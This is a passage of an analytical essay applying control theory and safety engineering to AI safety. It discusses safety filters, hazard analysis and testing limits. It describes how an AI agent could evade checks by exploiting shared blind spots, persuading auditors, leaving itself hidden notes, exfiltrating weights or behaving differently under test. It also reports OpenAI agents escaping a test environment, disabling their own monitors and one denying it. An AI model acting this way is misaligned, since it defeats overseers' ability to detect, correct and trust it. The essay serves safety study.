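where *α* is a positive constant. As the margin shrinks to zero, so does the permitted rate of loss, which means the system can approach the edge but cannot cross it. The function *h* qualifies as a barrier function only if, at every point in the safe set, the controller has some action available that satisfies the rule.

Take a cart on a track that must stay at or below *x* = 10 metres, with a controller that sets its speed *u*. The margin is *h* = 10 − *x*, and with *α* = 0.5 the rule becomes

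*u* ≤ 0.5(10 − *x*)

At *x* = 8 the cart may move at up to 1 metre per second, at *x* = 9 at up to half that, and at *x* = 10 it has to stop. A cart that starts at 8 and always moves at the maximum allowed speed is at 10 − 2*e*^(−0.5*t*) after *t* seconds, so it approaches 10 but never passes it.

Now suppose a wind adds 2 metres per second to the cart's speed, and nobody included wind in the model. The controller still uses its full allowance, so

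d*x*/d*t* = 0.5(10 − *x*) + 2 = 0.5(14 − *x*)

The cart crosses the limit after 0.8 seconds and drifts towards 14. Beyond 10 the rule sets a reverse speed, which is 1 metre per second at *x* = 12, but the wind is stronger until the two balance at 14. The motor and position sensor work perfectly, the controller follows the rule throughout, and the proof contains no mistake, but it assumes still air.

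An engineer who knows the wind never exceeds 2 metres per second can restore the guarantee by subtracting 2 from the allowance. But the cart then has to stop at the 6-metre mark on a calm day, which wastes 4 metres of track. The motor must also be able to reverse at 2 metres per second, because otherwise no rule could hold the cart at the limit. A guarantee therefore requires a bound on whatever the model leaves out and a controller strong enough to counteract it.

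Engineers often use such a rule in a safety filter, which changes another controller's action only if the action would break the rule. The filter is similar to Bloomfield and Rushby's guard. The method is attractive for AI because the proof does not depend on how the other controller chose the action. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes filters that correct a model's commands before they reach any machinery. It also notes that using a language model to set up a controller gives up formal guarantees that classical methods provide.

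### A safety filter for conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac want to put a filter of this kind around an AI system that talks to people. They distinguish people's values, which the system should promote, from their needs, which it must never violate. In their example, a child home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to put a bowl in the microwave does no immediate harm, but the child may pick a metal one. A filter that accounts for what the child might do next would have the chatbot specify a microwave-safe bowl.

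The child here has the same role as the ice on the road. The designers assume limits on what a person might conceivably do, and the filter has to keep the interaction safe even if the person behaves in the worst way those limits allow. It needs a fallback policy designed only to avoid catastrophe, and a monitor that predicts whether the fallback would still work after each proposed action. If the fallback would not work, the filter substitutes a different action.

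Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the interaction starts in a state that the monitor rates as safe, and the person stays within the assumed limits, the system will never enter its failure set. The theorem holds for any policy that proposes the actions, including one with bad goals. The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. The monitor has to predict correctly, and the failure set contains only the states in which the AI system infers that harm may have occurred. If the system's model omits the fact that metal sparks in a microwave, a child could start a fire by microwaving metal without the system entering its failure set. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that learned models will probably allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and that these leave room for rare disasters.

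They have since helped build such a filter. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to act as a guardrail for other models. In the main experiment, a model steers a simulated car around obstacles using a written description of the car's surroundings. The state consists only of the car's position and heading, and the failure set contains the states in which the car has hit something or left the road.

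| Who steers | Share of runs that failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, with minimal thinking | 59.4% |
| The trained guardrail | 18.8% |
| A similar guardrail that receives the exact state instead of text | 13.2% |

The guardrail passed 99% of the actions that turned out to be safe but caught only 56% of those that led to failure, because it overestimated its ability to recover. In a second experiment, it had to keep a shopping basket under $50 and succeeded from seven of eight starting points, the same number as GPT-4o with no special training.

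The team also showed why refusal, the usual safeguard for chatbots, is a poor one for physical machines. A rival guardrail that could only refuse had the lowest failure rate when guarding another model, but only because each refusal ended the simulation, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

This is useful engineering, but a failure rate of 18.8% is far from what the theorem guarantees. The driving task was an easy case because the experimenters could write down the state, the dynamics and the failure set exactly. Pandya and colleagues also relied on a simulator to detect failures reliably, and they call reliable detection an open challenge for many other kinds of agent.

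*BarrierSteer* (2026) moves the barrier inside the language model. A neural network learns a boundary between internal states that people have labelled safe and unsafe, and a barrier rule steers the model away from the unsafe side as it generates text. The rule can at best keep the model on the safe side of the learned boundary. Whether the text is harmless depends on the labels and on how accurate the boundary is for requests unlike those in the training data.

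### Two proposals from 2025

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research relies too heavily on observations about particular models, which are hard to compare or generalise. Perrier wants to base it on optimal control, the branch of control theory that looks for the actions that best meet a defined objective. The paper also sorts safeguards into ten layers, from computer hardware through training and behaviour up to society, so that researchers can see how they interact. For example, badly prepared training data can undermine a good filter one layer up.

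The paper's only optimality result concerns a toy model of two layers. A developer adjusts a model's weights *w* by an amount *u*, and the model's behaviour is a single score *y*, such as its toxicity:

*w*(next) = *w* − *u* + noise

*y* = *c* · *w* + noise

The developer knows *c*, the list of numbers that converts weights into a score, but cannot see the weights. A Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate a hidden state from noisy measurements, infers them from the scores, and a feedback rule calculates the next adjustment from that estimate. A textbook theorem guarantees that this combination has the lowest expected cost.

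The toy model almost reverses the real difficulty. Developers of real models can read every weight, but they do not know how the weights produce behaviour, which *c* represents. A fixed list of numbers could not describe that relationship either, because it is far from linear and changes with the prompt. Minimising expected cost also does not guarantee safety, since a controller can do well on average and still occasionally cross a limit.

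Perrier answers the complaint about complexity by noting that control theory has methods for uncertain systems and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. This is true when someone can say how large the model's error might be, as with a wind of at most 2 metres per second. Nobody can yet do this for AI agents, and Perrier lists "tractable but faithful formal models" of them as future work.

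*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) explains more directly why existing control theory does not transfer to neural networks. Control theory analyses explicit equations, while a neural network's behaviour is implicit in its weights. Control engineers also use "stability" to mean that a system returns to its state after a disturbance, while some AI researchers use it to mean that a model keeps working when the data change. The engineers' definition applies to an AI system that plans its actions over time, but not to a program that labels photographs one at a time, because that program has no state to return to.

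Ullrich and colleagues divide AI systems into static, non-stationary and dynamic ones, and set out to define stability, robustness and sensitivity for all three. Their approach, which they call "data control", is an abstract foundation for others to refine, not a safety guarantee for any particular AI system. Control engineers also had to agree on what stability meant before they could prove that a system was stable.

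Newer work has not closed the gap. *Controllable AI* (2026), which treats generative models as dynamical systems, describes a controller that observes only a readout, not the model's internal state, and calls its framework "far from being a finished theory". *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) represents an agent's memory, learning and tool use as parts of a feedback loop. It leaves open when such a loop would stay stable if the agent's objective changed, the case that people worried about misalignment most want solved.

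### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious proposal, and it comes mainly from computer scientists, including Russell and Omohundro. It argues that testing alone will never justify enough confidence in a powerful system. It compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

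The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. The proposal grades possible world models and specifications. World models range from none, through black-box simulators, to models verified against the laws of physics. The highest grade of specification would cover everything people might want in every context, and nobody expects to write one soon.

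They acknowledge that even a modest specification can be hard to write. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. The designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

A sceptic might object that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

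(1 − *ε*)^*n*

For 1,000 steps, an *ε* of one in a million gives 99.9%, but an *ε* of one in a thousand gives only 37%. An agent that works for days takes a great many steps, so the world model would have to be extremely good.

They also argue that an AI system must have an accurate picture of the world to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI becomes that dangerous, good enough world models must be possible. This argument is clever but not quite sufficient, because a system can cause harm by predicting the results of one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose. Their last reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. That is an advantage because reviewers can look for what the assumptions leave out, and someone reading those about the cart might have asked about wind.

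Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would make proofs easier to produce, and since 2024 AI systems have become very good at producing proofs that a computer can check. The other two components have progressed less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities but notes that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

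Brooks's "vain hope" remark has held up poorly as a prediction about how hard it is to find proofs. His doubt about large AI systems still stands, because they have no precise specification to check them against. Safety filters partly avoid his objection, since they require a theorem about the filter and its surroundings, not about the model. Their designers still need to know the limits of what the model can do.

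### Yampolskiy's argument that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that no method will ever fully control an advanced AI system. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to "Please stop the car!":

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Implicit control: it stops at the first safe place.
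- Aligned control: it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: it waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it has decided that the passenger needs exercise.

Yampolskiy argues that none of the four types of control provides both safety and control. He challenges explicit control with a paradox in which someone orders the AI system to disobey. The system violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. Under delegated control, the machine makes the decisions, so people have no control. He treats the other two types as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

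Yampolskiy's paradox and control engineering use "control" in different senses. For Yampolskiy, explicit control means that the system carries out every order. Engineers mean that a controller can keep a system's state where it should be, and they do not expect it to meet contradictory targets. A room's heating can be under control even though it cannot bring the room to 18°C and 22°C at the same time. The order to disobey does not specify a state, so it has no bearing on whether a cart stays below 10 metres or an AI system stays off the internet.

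Yampolskiy later conceded much of this. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) say the proof holds "under degenerate conditions" and only for explicit control. They add that it applies equally to people, and even to a person's control over themselves. The proof would therefore also show that nobody can control an employee, which makes it weak evidence about AI in particular.

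Yampolskiy does use "control" in the engineer's sense when he cites results from control theory, but those results limit only perfect control. The Good Regulator theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people would have to model a superintelligence to control it. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem covers optimal regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. Yampolskiy also quotes the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who showed that a regulator that responds only to errors can never remove them entirely. The thermostat that held a room at 18°C instead of 20°C had this defect, but the room was still comfortable to live in.

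Yampolskiy would answer that a superintelligence is not a heating system, and that there is "no such thing as partial safety" when human survival is at stake. He has a point about the stakes, but engineers have never been absolutely certain that an aircraft or a reactor is safe either. A proof that certainty is impossible does not show whether the risk would be one in ten or one in a billion.

His claim that people must choose between safety and control is also too strong. The flight computers on some airliners block commands that would stall the aircraft, but the pilot still decides where to fly. The pilot gives up a little control and gains a good deal of safety, if the computer's sensors are working correctly.

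A separate argument comes from the theory of computation. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being harmless. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) cites earlier researchers who used the theorem to conclude that nobody can impose alignment on an arbitrary system after it is built. Programmers can still prove that a particular program has such a property if they wrote it with a proof in mind, and a regulator could refuse to approve any other kind. This does not help much with today's frontier models, because their developers did not design them to make proofs possible.

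### What someone would have to write down

To give a language-model agent a guarantee like the cart's, its designers would have to write down its state, its dynamics, the forbidden region and a limit on outside disturbances. How feasible this is depends on the task.

| | Agent that buys groceries | Agent that answers questions |
|---|---|---|
| State | The money in the owner's account | What each user knows, intends and has access to |
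| Dynamics | A purchase lowers the balance by its price | How people act on what they read |
| Forbidden region | A balance below $800, the owner's rent | Any state in which an answer has led to serious harm |
| Disturbances | Subscription renewals of up to $60 | Everything else that influences the users |

A safety filter is easy to specify for the shopping agent. If the account holds $1,000, blocking any purchase over $140 protects the $800 rent even if the $60 subscriptions renew the same day. A filter whose designer forgot the subscriptions would allow a $200 purchase, and the balance could fall to $740. The correct filter works for any language model, however capable or badly behaved, as long as the model has no other way to spend the money. For the agent that answers questions, nobody can fill in any row with something a computer could check.

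Loss of control mostly falls under the harder case. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic outcome as a state from which it is impossible to return to the desired states. This definition would suit reachability analysis well if anyone could list the catastrophic states, but they would include political and economic conditions that nobody knows how to put into equations.

Engineers can still express parts of the problem in terms of control theory. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte, and a separate device limits the data leaving the building to a gigabyte a day. The state is the amount of data that has left, the device limits how fast it can grow, and the forbidden region starts at one terabyte. A complete copy would take about 1,000 days to get out, and greater intelligence alone would not shorten that time. But the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the model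 could find a way to compress the weights or persuade an employee to carry out a hard drive.

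## Whether safety methods hold when the system can act against its controllers

A device that lets only a gigabyte a day leave the building is no protection against an employee with a hard drive. Safety engineers would usually leave that employee to the security department. But if the model talked the employee into it, the threat comes from the very system the device should contain. Risk researchers argue that much of safety engineering does not allow for this, because it relies on three assumptions:

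1. Faults do not choose their moment.
2. Tests resemble operation.
3. Accidents teach people something before the damage is final.

Engineers can answer that careful members of their profession never fully relied on any of them.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

Suppose an AI agent writes code, and two automated checks look for dangerous changes. Each check misses 1 dangerous change in 1,000. If the misses are independent, only 1 dangerous change in a million gets past both checks.

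Now suppose the checks share a blind spot, such as an unusual file format that neither can read, and that 1 dangerous change in 2,000 falls into it. Each check still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, so somebody testing them separately would notice nothing. How much gets past the pair depends on where the dangerous changes come from:

| Source of the dangerous changes | Share that passes both checks |
|---|---|
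| Random mistakes, if the checks miss independently | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Random mistakes, with the shared blind spot | About 1 in 2,000 |
| A process that selects changes in the blind spot | All of them |

Engineers have known about shared blind spots for decades. Knight and Leveson found them in programs written by different people, and nuclear engineers allow for them by assuming that some fraction of a component's failures will also disable its backup. Here the fraction is a half, which raises the estimate from one in a million to one in 2,000. Such corrections don't work for an agent that looks for the blind spots, because its success depends on what it knows about the checks and hardly at all on their average failure rate.

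An engineer who thinks that machines have no intentions still has a reason to worry about selection, because it doesn't require malice or even a plan. An agent that responds to every block by trying another approach at random has about a 63% chance of getting something dangerous through within 2,000 attempts. Training can have a similar effect if a developer rewards an agent for code that passes both checks, because training favours whatever passes, and code in the blind spot always does.

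The company has two fairly easy defences. It can stop the agent and investigate after the first block, which gives an agent choosing at random only a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. It can also keep the checks out of training. Neither defence works against an agent that can already locate the blind spot.

Security engineers start by assuming that somebody will look for a weakness in the system. *AI safety mindset*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes Schneier's distinction between good engineering, which involves thinking about how to make things work, and the security mindset, which involves thinking about how to make them fail. Control engineers learned the difference from Stuxnet, malicious software that probably targeted centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Lecture slides from the University of Maine explain that it became active only on computers with a particular Siemens control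 program. It then ran the centrifuges too fast and too slow until they broke, while reporting that everything was fine, and a feedback loop cannot correct an error that is missing from its sensor readings.

Aviation has also had saboteurs. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, then locked him out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001, and the co-pilot used that safety measure to defeat another, the presence of a second pilot.

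The engineers are right that deliberate attack is nothing new to them, but their defences against insiders rely on facts about people. Very few pilots want to crash, and two who do are unlikely to share a cockpit, so a second pilot is normally a good check on the first. A second copy of an AI model may not be, because it could have the same harmful tendency as the first. AI developers also have to avoid creating an attacker, whereas security engineers mostly defend against attackers they did not create.

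### Hazard analysis with the adversary inside

Some researchers have tried to join the two traditions by putting an untrustworthy AI system into Leveson's diagrams. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) starts from a safety case sketched by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, in which an AI company lets a possibly untrustworthy agent run research experiments on its internal network. The danger is that the agent will send the company's secret code to somebody outside. A weaker model and a second copy of the agent rate how suspicious its work is, a human auditor inspects the suspicious cases, and ordinary software wipes the agent's memory between tasks.

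Mylius mapped who instructs whom, asked STPA's four questions about each instruction, and traced four of the resulting dangers to possible causes.

| Danger | Possible cause | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team catches an attempted theft but delays the shutdown | Managers want an important experiment to finish | Authority for security staff to overrule research managers |
| A memory wipe fails | A bug leaves some information behind | A check that the wipe worked |
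| The auditor approves malicious code | The agent has persuaded the auditor | A second opinion, and regular changes of auditor |
| The agent passes notes to itself through files it may edit | Reviewers do not look for patterns of small edits | Tighter limits on which files each task may use |

The delayed shutdown is probably the most useful of these findings. The safeguard detects the agent's attempted theft, and the agent does nothing clever afterward, but the company still loses its code because nobody with enough authority acts. Someone who thinks mainly about how a hostile model might evade detection could easily overlook this failure. Researchers on hostile AI already look for tricks like the persuaded auditor and the hidden notes.

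Mylius acknowledges that Korbak's group never intended its sketch to be exhaustive and that another systematic method might have found the same causes. A fair comparison would need two teams to analyse the same real system, one with STPA and one without. Mylius instead recommends that a company try STPA on a single threat, with one or two people. Google ran a similar pilot on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if found earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. Those incidents did not involve an adversary, so the pilot is better evidence about how much work STPA takes than about how well it works against a hostile agent.

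*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple loop in which people control a process that includes an AI model, and lists ways the model could make each part of the loop fail. The list is meant for analysts to use on many different systems. One entry, taken directly from the risk argument, is an AI system that has goals its designers did not intend and obeys instructions, including an instruction to shut down, only when they do not interfere with those goals.

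Barrett and colleagues classify this as a failure of the controller's process model, the same kind of failure that probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. The operators believe the off switch works because the system has shut down every time they pressed it. If the system had no reason to resist on any of those occasions, they don't show whether it will shut down when it has one.

Barrett and colleagues also offer some reassurance, since analysts have already applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of people who collectively know far more. Executives, like AI developers, depend on minds that they cannot inspect and that may deceive them. Barrett and colleagues add that AI may differ in its speed and in how widely it can deceive. Another difference is that employees disagree with each other and some report wrongdoing, which gives an executive far more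 protection than a staff made up of copies of one person would.

Their table covers only the simplest case, leaving out AI agents working together, systems that improve themselves, and the managers and regulators above the operators. They write that it is an open question whether the framework could be applied to AGI or anything beyond it. Even if nobody could build an effective control structure for such a system, the analysis might be useful because it could persuade the designers not to build the system.

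*Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay named after one of Leveson's books, focuses on the levels above the operators. Its author modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. The essay describes AI development as a hierarchy in which the public and its regulators oversee companies, and company leaders oversee research and deployment, which in turn shape the agent. An AI agent could interfere at any of these levels by falsifying the logs a company relies on, sabotaging research, misleading managers, lobbying a regulator or spreading propaganda. The essay concludes that safety is therefore potentially a security engineering problem.

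A system safety engineer might reply that controlled processes have always influenced their controllers. Boeing's own employees did much of the FAA's approval work on the 737 MAX, and industries regularly lobby their regulators. That is true, but in these cases the influence came from companies rather than from the products being regulated. Inspectors could examine an aircraft without wondering whether it had influenced their training, their tools or the law. An AI system that influences its controllers in these ways is still only a possibility, and the essay lists ways this could happen without estimating how likely any of them is.

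The essay's most practical point is that control may be lost through a series of smaller breaches, each making the next one easier. If a company automates its research, for example, fewer people can notice and report misconduct, so a later act of sabotage is more likely to succeed. Engineers can therefore measure warning signs long before any final breach, such as a drop in the number of people who can see the logs and stop a deployment. The essay also suggests using AI to strengthen oversight, for instance by tracing which system took an action.

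### When the test is not the job

Engineers have rarely assumed that tests match operation, and they shake, freeze and overload components because ordinary use will sometimes be harsher than the laboratory. They have also encountered products that behave differently when tested. From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the standard emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust while driving, and European regulators later added road tests to the approval process.

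The remedy was to test the car where people use it. Developers can do much the same for most AI misbehaviour. OpenAI writes that a useful evaluation should resemble real deployment, including the length of the tasks. After incidents with a new model, the company paused internal use of the model and built tests from the failures it had observed. Models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use. OpenAI has thus found that it can make tests more like real use, at least for failures it has already seen.

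Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this cannot work for the failure that matters most. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. An online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, imagines testing whether a colleague, Bob, could be trusted as national dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so the trial shows little about what he would do with an army. Likewise, they argue, developers can safely test an AI system only while it has no real chance of taking over, so the tests show little about what it would do if it had one.

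A developer could try to trick the system into thinking it had a chance to act against its controllers. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled, which is not the kind they fear. Testing a Volkswagen's emissions on the road does not have this problem, because a car that pollutes during the test does no more harm than in ordinary driving.

An alignment researcher answers them in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, arguing that in practice there will be many Bobs. Companies will deploy one model after another, give each more responsibility than the last, and see how it behaves. To reach the dictator's office undetected, every model would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

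The strength of this reply depends on when the bad tendency first appears. Suppose five successive generations of a model have it, and each has only a 50% chance of hiding it. The chance that all five hide it is about 3%, so people would almost certainly get a warning. If the tendency first appears in a model that hides it 99% of the time, they probably would not. A commenter on the essay describes a version of the second case where AI systems learn to hide the tendency reliably long before they can take over. Researchers could then study only the systems that are bad at hiding it, and would have to hope that their findings applied to the others.

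Some models have already shown unwanted tendencies, which is some evidence for the many Bobs. The second case is still possible, because nobody can count the tendencies that tests have missed.

### Learning from accidents

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington narrowly missed a mountain after misunderstanding an instruction. The airline warned its own pilots but not those of other companies. About six weeks later, a TWA airliner hit the same mountain on the same approach, killing 92 people. Within two years, NASA was running a confidential system for anyone in American aviation to report near misses.

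Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, wants an equivalent for AI. She answers the objection that today's fixes will not work on a superintelligence by arguing that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict rules through decades of learning from failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what information developers should keep in case investigators ask for it.

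Pilots learned so much from near misses because hazards such as mountains stayed the same. Reports about AI agents are less dependable if fixing the tricks that people notice selects for tricks they don't, as it may. The reports would still be valuable, but a drop in their number could mean either that agents are safer or that their failures are better hidden.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to three less forgiving fields than aviation. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, summarises the parallels:

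- Space probes: defects often appear only after launch, when no engineer can reach the probe.
- Nuclear reactors: a chain reaction can grow faster than people can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow.
- Computer security: a defence has to hold in every odd case that an intelligent attacker might find, and with AI the attacker could be the system itself.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) uses the Viking 1 lander to develop the first comparison. The lander's designers knew that nobody could repair it on Mars, so they built it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, after six years of operation, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This cut the radio link, the engineers' only means of correcting the error, and they never regained contact.

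One of Yudkowsky's readers restated the argument as control theory. A controller keeps a system on course as long as it can correct errors faster than they grow. When Viking's antenna turned away from Earth, the rate of correction dropped to zero. An advanced AI system could slow correction by interfering with its overseers, and could make errors grow faster by acting more quickly than the overseers do. This version is more useful than saying that people get only one try, because engineers can ask how large each rate is.

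How fast a fault spreads relative to how fast engineers can fix it matters more than what they learn from the first accident. Suppose a fault spreads from computer to computer, and engineers notice it at 100 machines and need six days to fix it. If the number of affected machines doubles every three days, it reaches 400 before the repair. If it doubles every six hours, it could in principle reach 1.7 billion, even though the engineers learned the same thing from the first 100 machines.

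The essay on the many Bobs predicts that AI will improve continuously and that accidents will therefore grow gradually too, which resembles Brooks's argument about gradual arrival. A nuclear reactor shows why continuous improvement may not keep accidents gradual. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and slightly under 1% of the neutrons appear after a delay of seconds. While the reaction needs those late neutrons to grow, its power rises slowly enough for people and machinery to control. Once each generation exceeds the last by more than about 0.65%, the reaction can grow without them, and its power can multiply in a fraction of a second. An operator who had raised that excess smoothly from 0.1% to 0.6% would have learned from experience to expect plenty of warning, and would be wrong once it passed 0.65%.

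Physicists knew about delayed neutrons before anyone built a reactor, so they did not have to learn about that threshold from an explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that engineers sometimes succeed on a first attempt when they have a strong theory, but say that AI researchers have nothing comparable. Nobody has shown that AI has a threshold of this kind, though. Kraus asks why the two expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study and the first ones too dangerous to let fail. He also points out that the comparison with nuclear technology can support the opposite conclusion, because nuclear weapons developed from other explosives, while AI has developed mostly from fairly harmless chatbots.

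The *non-review* also fairly complains that the book describes reactors and spacecraft that failed but none of the many that worked. Both Viking landers, for example, reached Mars safely. Even before Chernobyl, according to another of Yudkowsky's readers, classified reports had predicted how that type of reactor could explode, and the manuals prohibited the dangerous conditions. But the control room did not display the figure that operators needed to avoid them. Leveson would recognise this as missing feedback, which people can correct before an accident if they act on what they know.

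Yudkowsky doubts that experiments on weaker systems teach enough, though he does not claim that they teach nothing. His critics expect more of the lessons to carry over, and several of his readers say the disagreement is about how much. A historical example cannot settle that. The best evidence would be a record of how well safety methods developed on one generation of models worked when researchers tried them, unchanged, on a much more capable one.

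Learning also requires people to respond. Schneier's *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* (2022) argued that methods of attack develop faster than defences, and that once an attack could destroy humanity, "our inability to be proactive becomes fatal". In 2023 he expected to recognise new AI security risks before they arrived. These views are compatible if people see a danger and still do too little about it.

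Kraus makes a related criticism of the book's central story, in which a company barely tests an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody suspects the AI when disaster follows. Kraus is right that assuming complete neglect was too pessimistic, since by 2026 developers were publishing long risk reports and outside organisations were reviewing them. However, OpenAI's experience that year shows partial neglect.

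### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reports on OpenAI's own technical account, the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. One monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Smaller failures had preceded the breach, as Brooks and the many-Bobs essay would predict, but had not prevented it. The breach was still survivable, and OpenAI published enough about it for others to learn from.

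OpenAI's disclosures in October bear more directly on whether agents act against their controllers. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two incidents during internal coding work. One agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, an agent running on a different model removed its monitor while copying code from another project. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports that one of the agents later denied what it had done. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring off.

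There are three possible explanations for why the agents disabled monitors. If these were ordinary faults, agents should disable monitors about as often as they break similar software. If the agents were over-persistent, they should remove a monitor when it gets in the way of a task. If they were opposing their overseers, they should remove monitors that are not in the way, perhaps just before doing something a monitor would catch.

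The first incident looks most like over-persistence. OpenAI had told the agent not to send messages on the workplace chat application, and if the security alerts appeared there, switching them off was a far too literal way to obey. This closely resembles the delivery robot that keeps its distance from pedestrians by never leaving the depot.

The second is harder to classify. Someone copying code can leave out a monitor through carelessness, and the omission would then be close to an ordinary fault. The denial is more troubling because a system hiding its behaviour would also deny it. But language models also misreport their own work when they have nothing to hide, so the denial is only modest evidence of opposition. Proof that the agent had used the unmonitored time for something forbidden would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI had not decided whether the cause was excessive zeal in following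 instructions or a tendency to evade monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

Whether an agent is careless, literal-minded or hostile, it should not have permission to change its own monitor, just as Koopman's emergency button should not depend on the computer that drives the car. A company could remove that permission without settling any question about its models' goals.

The explanation matters much more for what happens next, because clearer instructions and better training should make over-persistence less common but might leave a tendency to evade monitoring in place, teaching the model to avoid only the kinds of evasion that people notice. OpenAI could get some evidence by repeating the two jobs many times with monitors that do not obstruct the work. If the agents leave those monitors alone and have not worked out that the job is a test, over-persistence becomes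 the better explanation.

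## What machine capability amounts to in the physical world

The OpenAI agents that disabled their monitors were editing code inside the company, and a roboticist might ask what such an agent could do to anyone outside it. Roboticists judge a machine's capability by how reliably it does its job in places nobody has prepared for it, whereas people who worry about catastrophic AI risk judge it by how well a system solves problems in general. They expect a system that is good enough at this to find its own means of acting, much as a chief executive can get a factory built without doing any of the construction.

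### Performance and competence

Brooks argued in 2017 that people constantly infer general competence from one good performance, and that this habit misleads them about machines. A tourist who gets clear directions from a stranger, for example, may well ask the same person how to pay for the bus. An image-labelling program of the time could correctly caption a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park", but it could not answer questions about what shape a Frisbee is or whether a person can eat one.

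Current AI models answer such questions easily. Brooks's claim that no program understood a page of code as well as a beginning student is even more outdated. METR gives software tasks to skilled people and to AI models, and times the people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes on half its attempts. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

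Brooks's warning still applies to the 27-hour figure, because it comes from tasks whose answers METR can check. Models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on everyday work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam had to convert one kind of score into another to make the estimates, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of 33.

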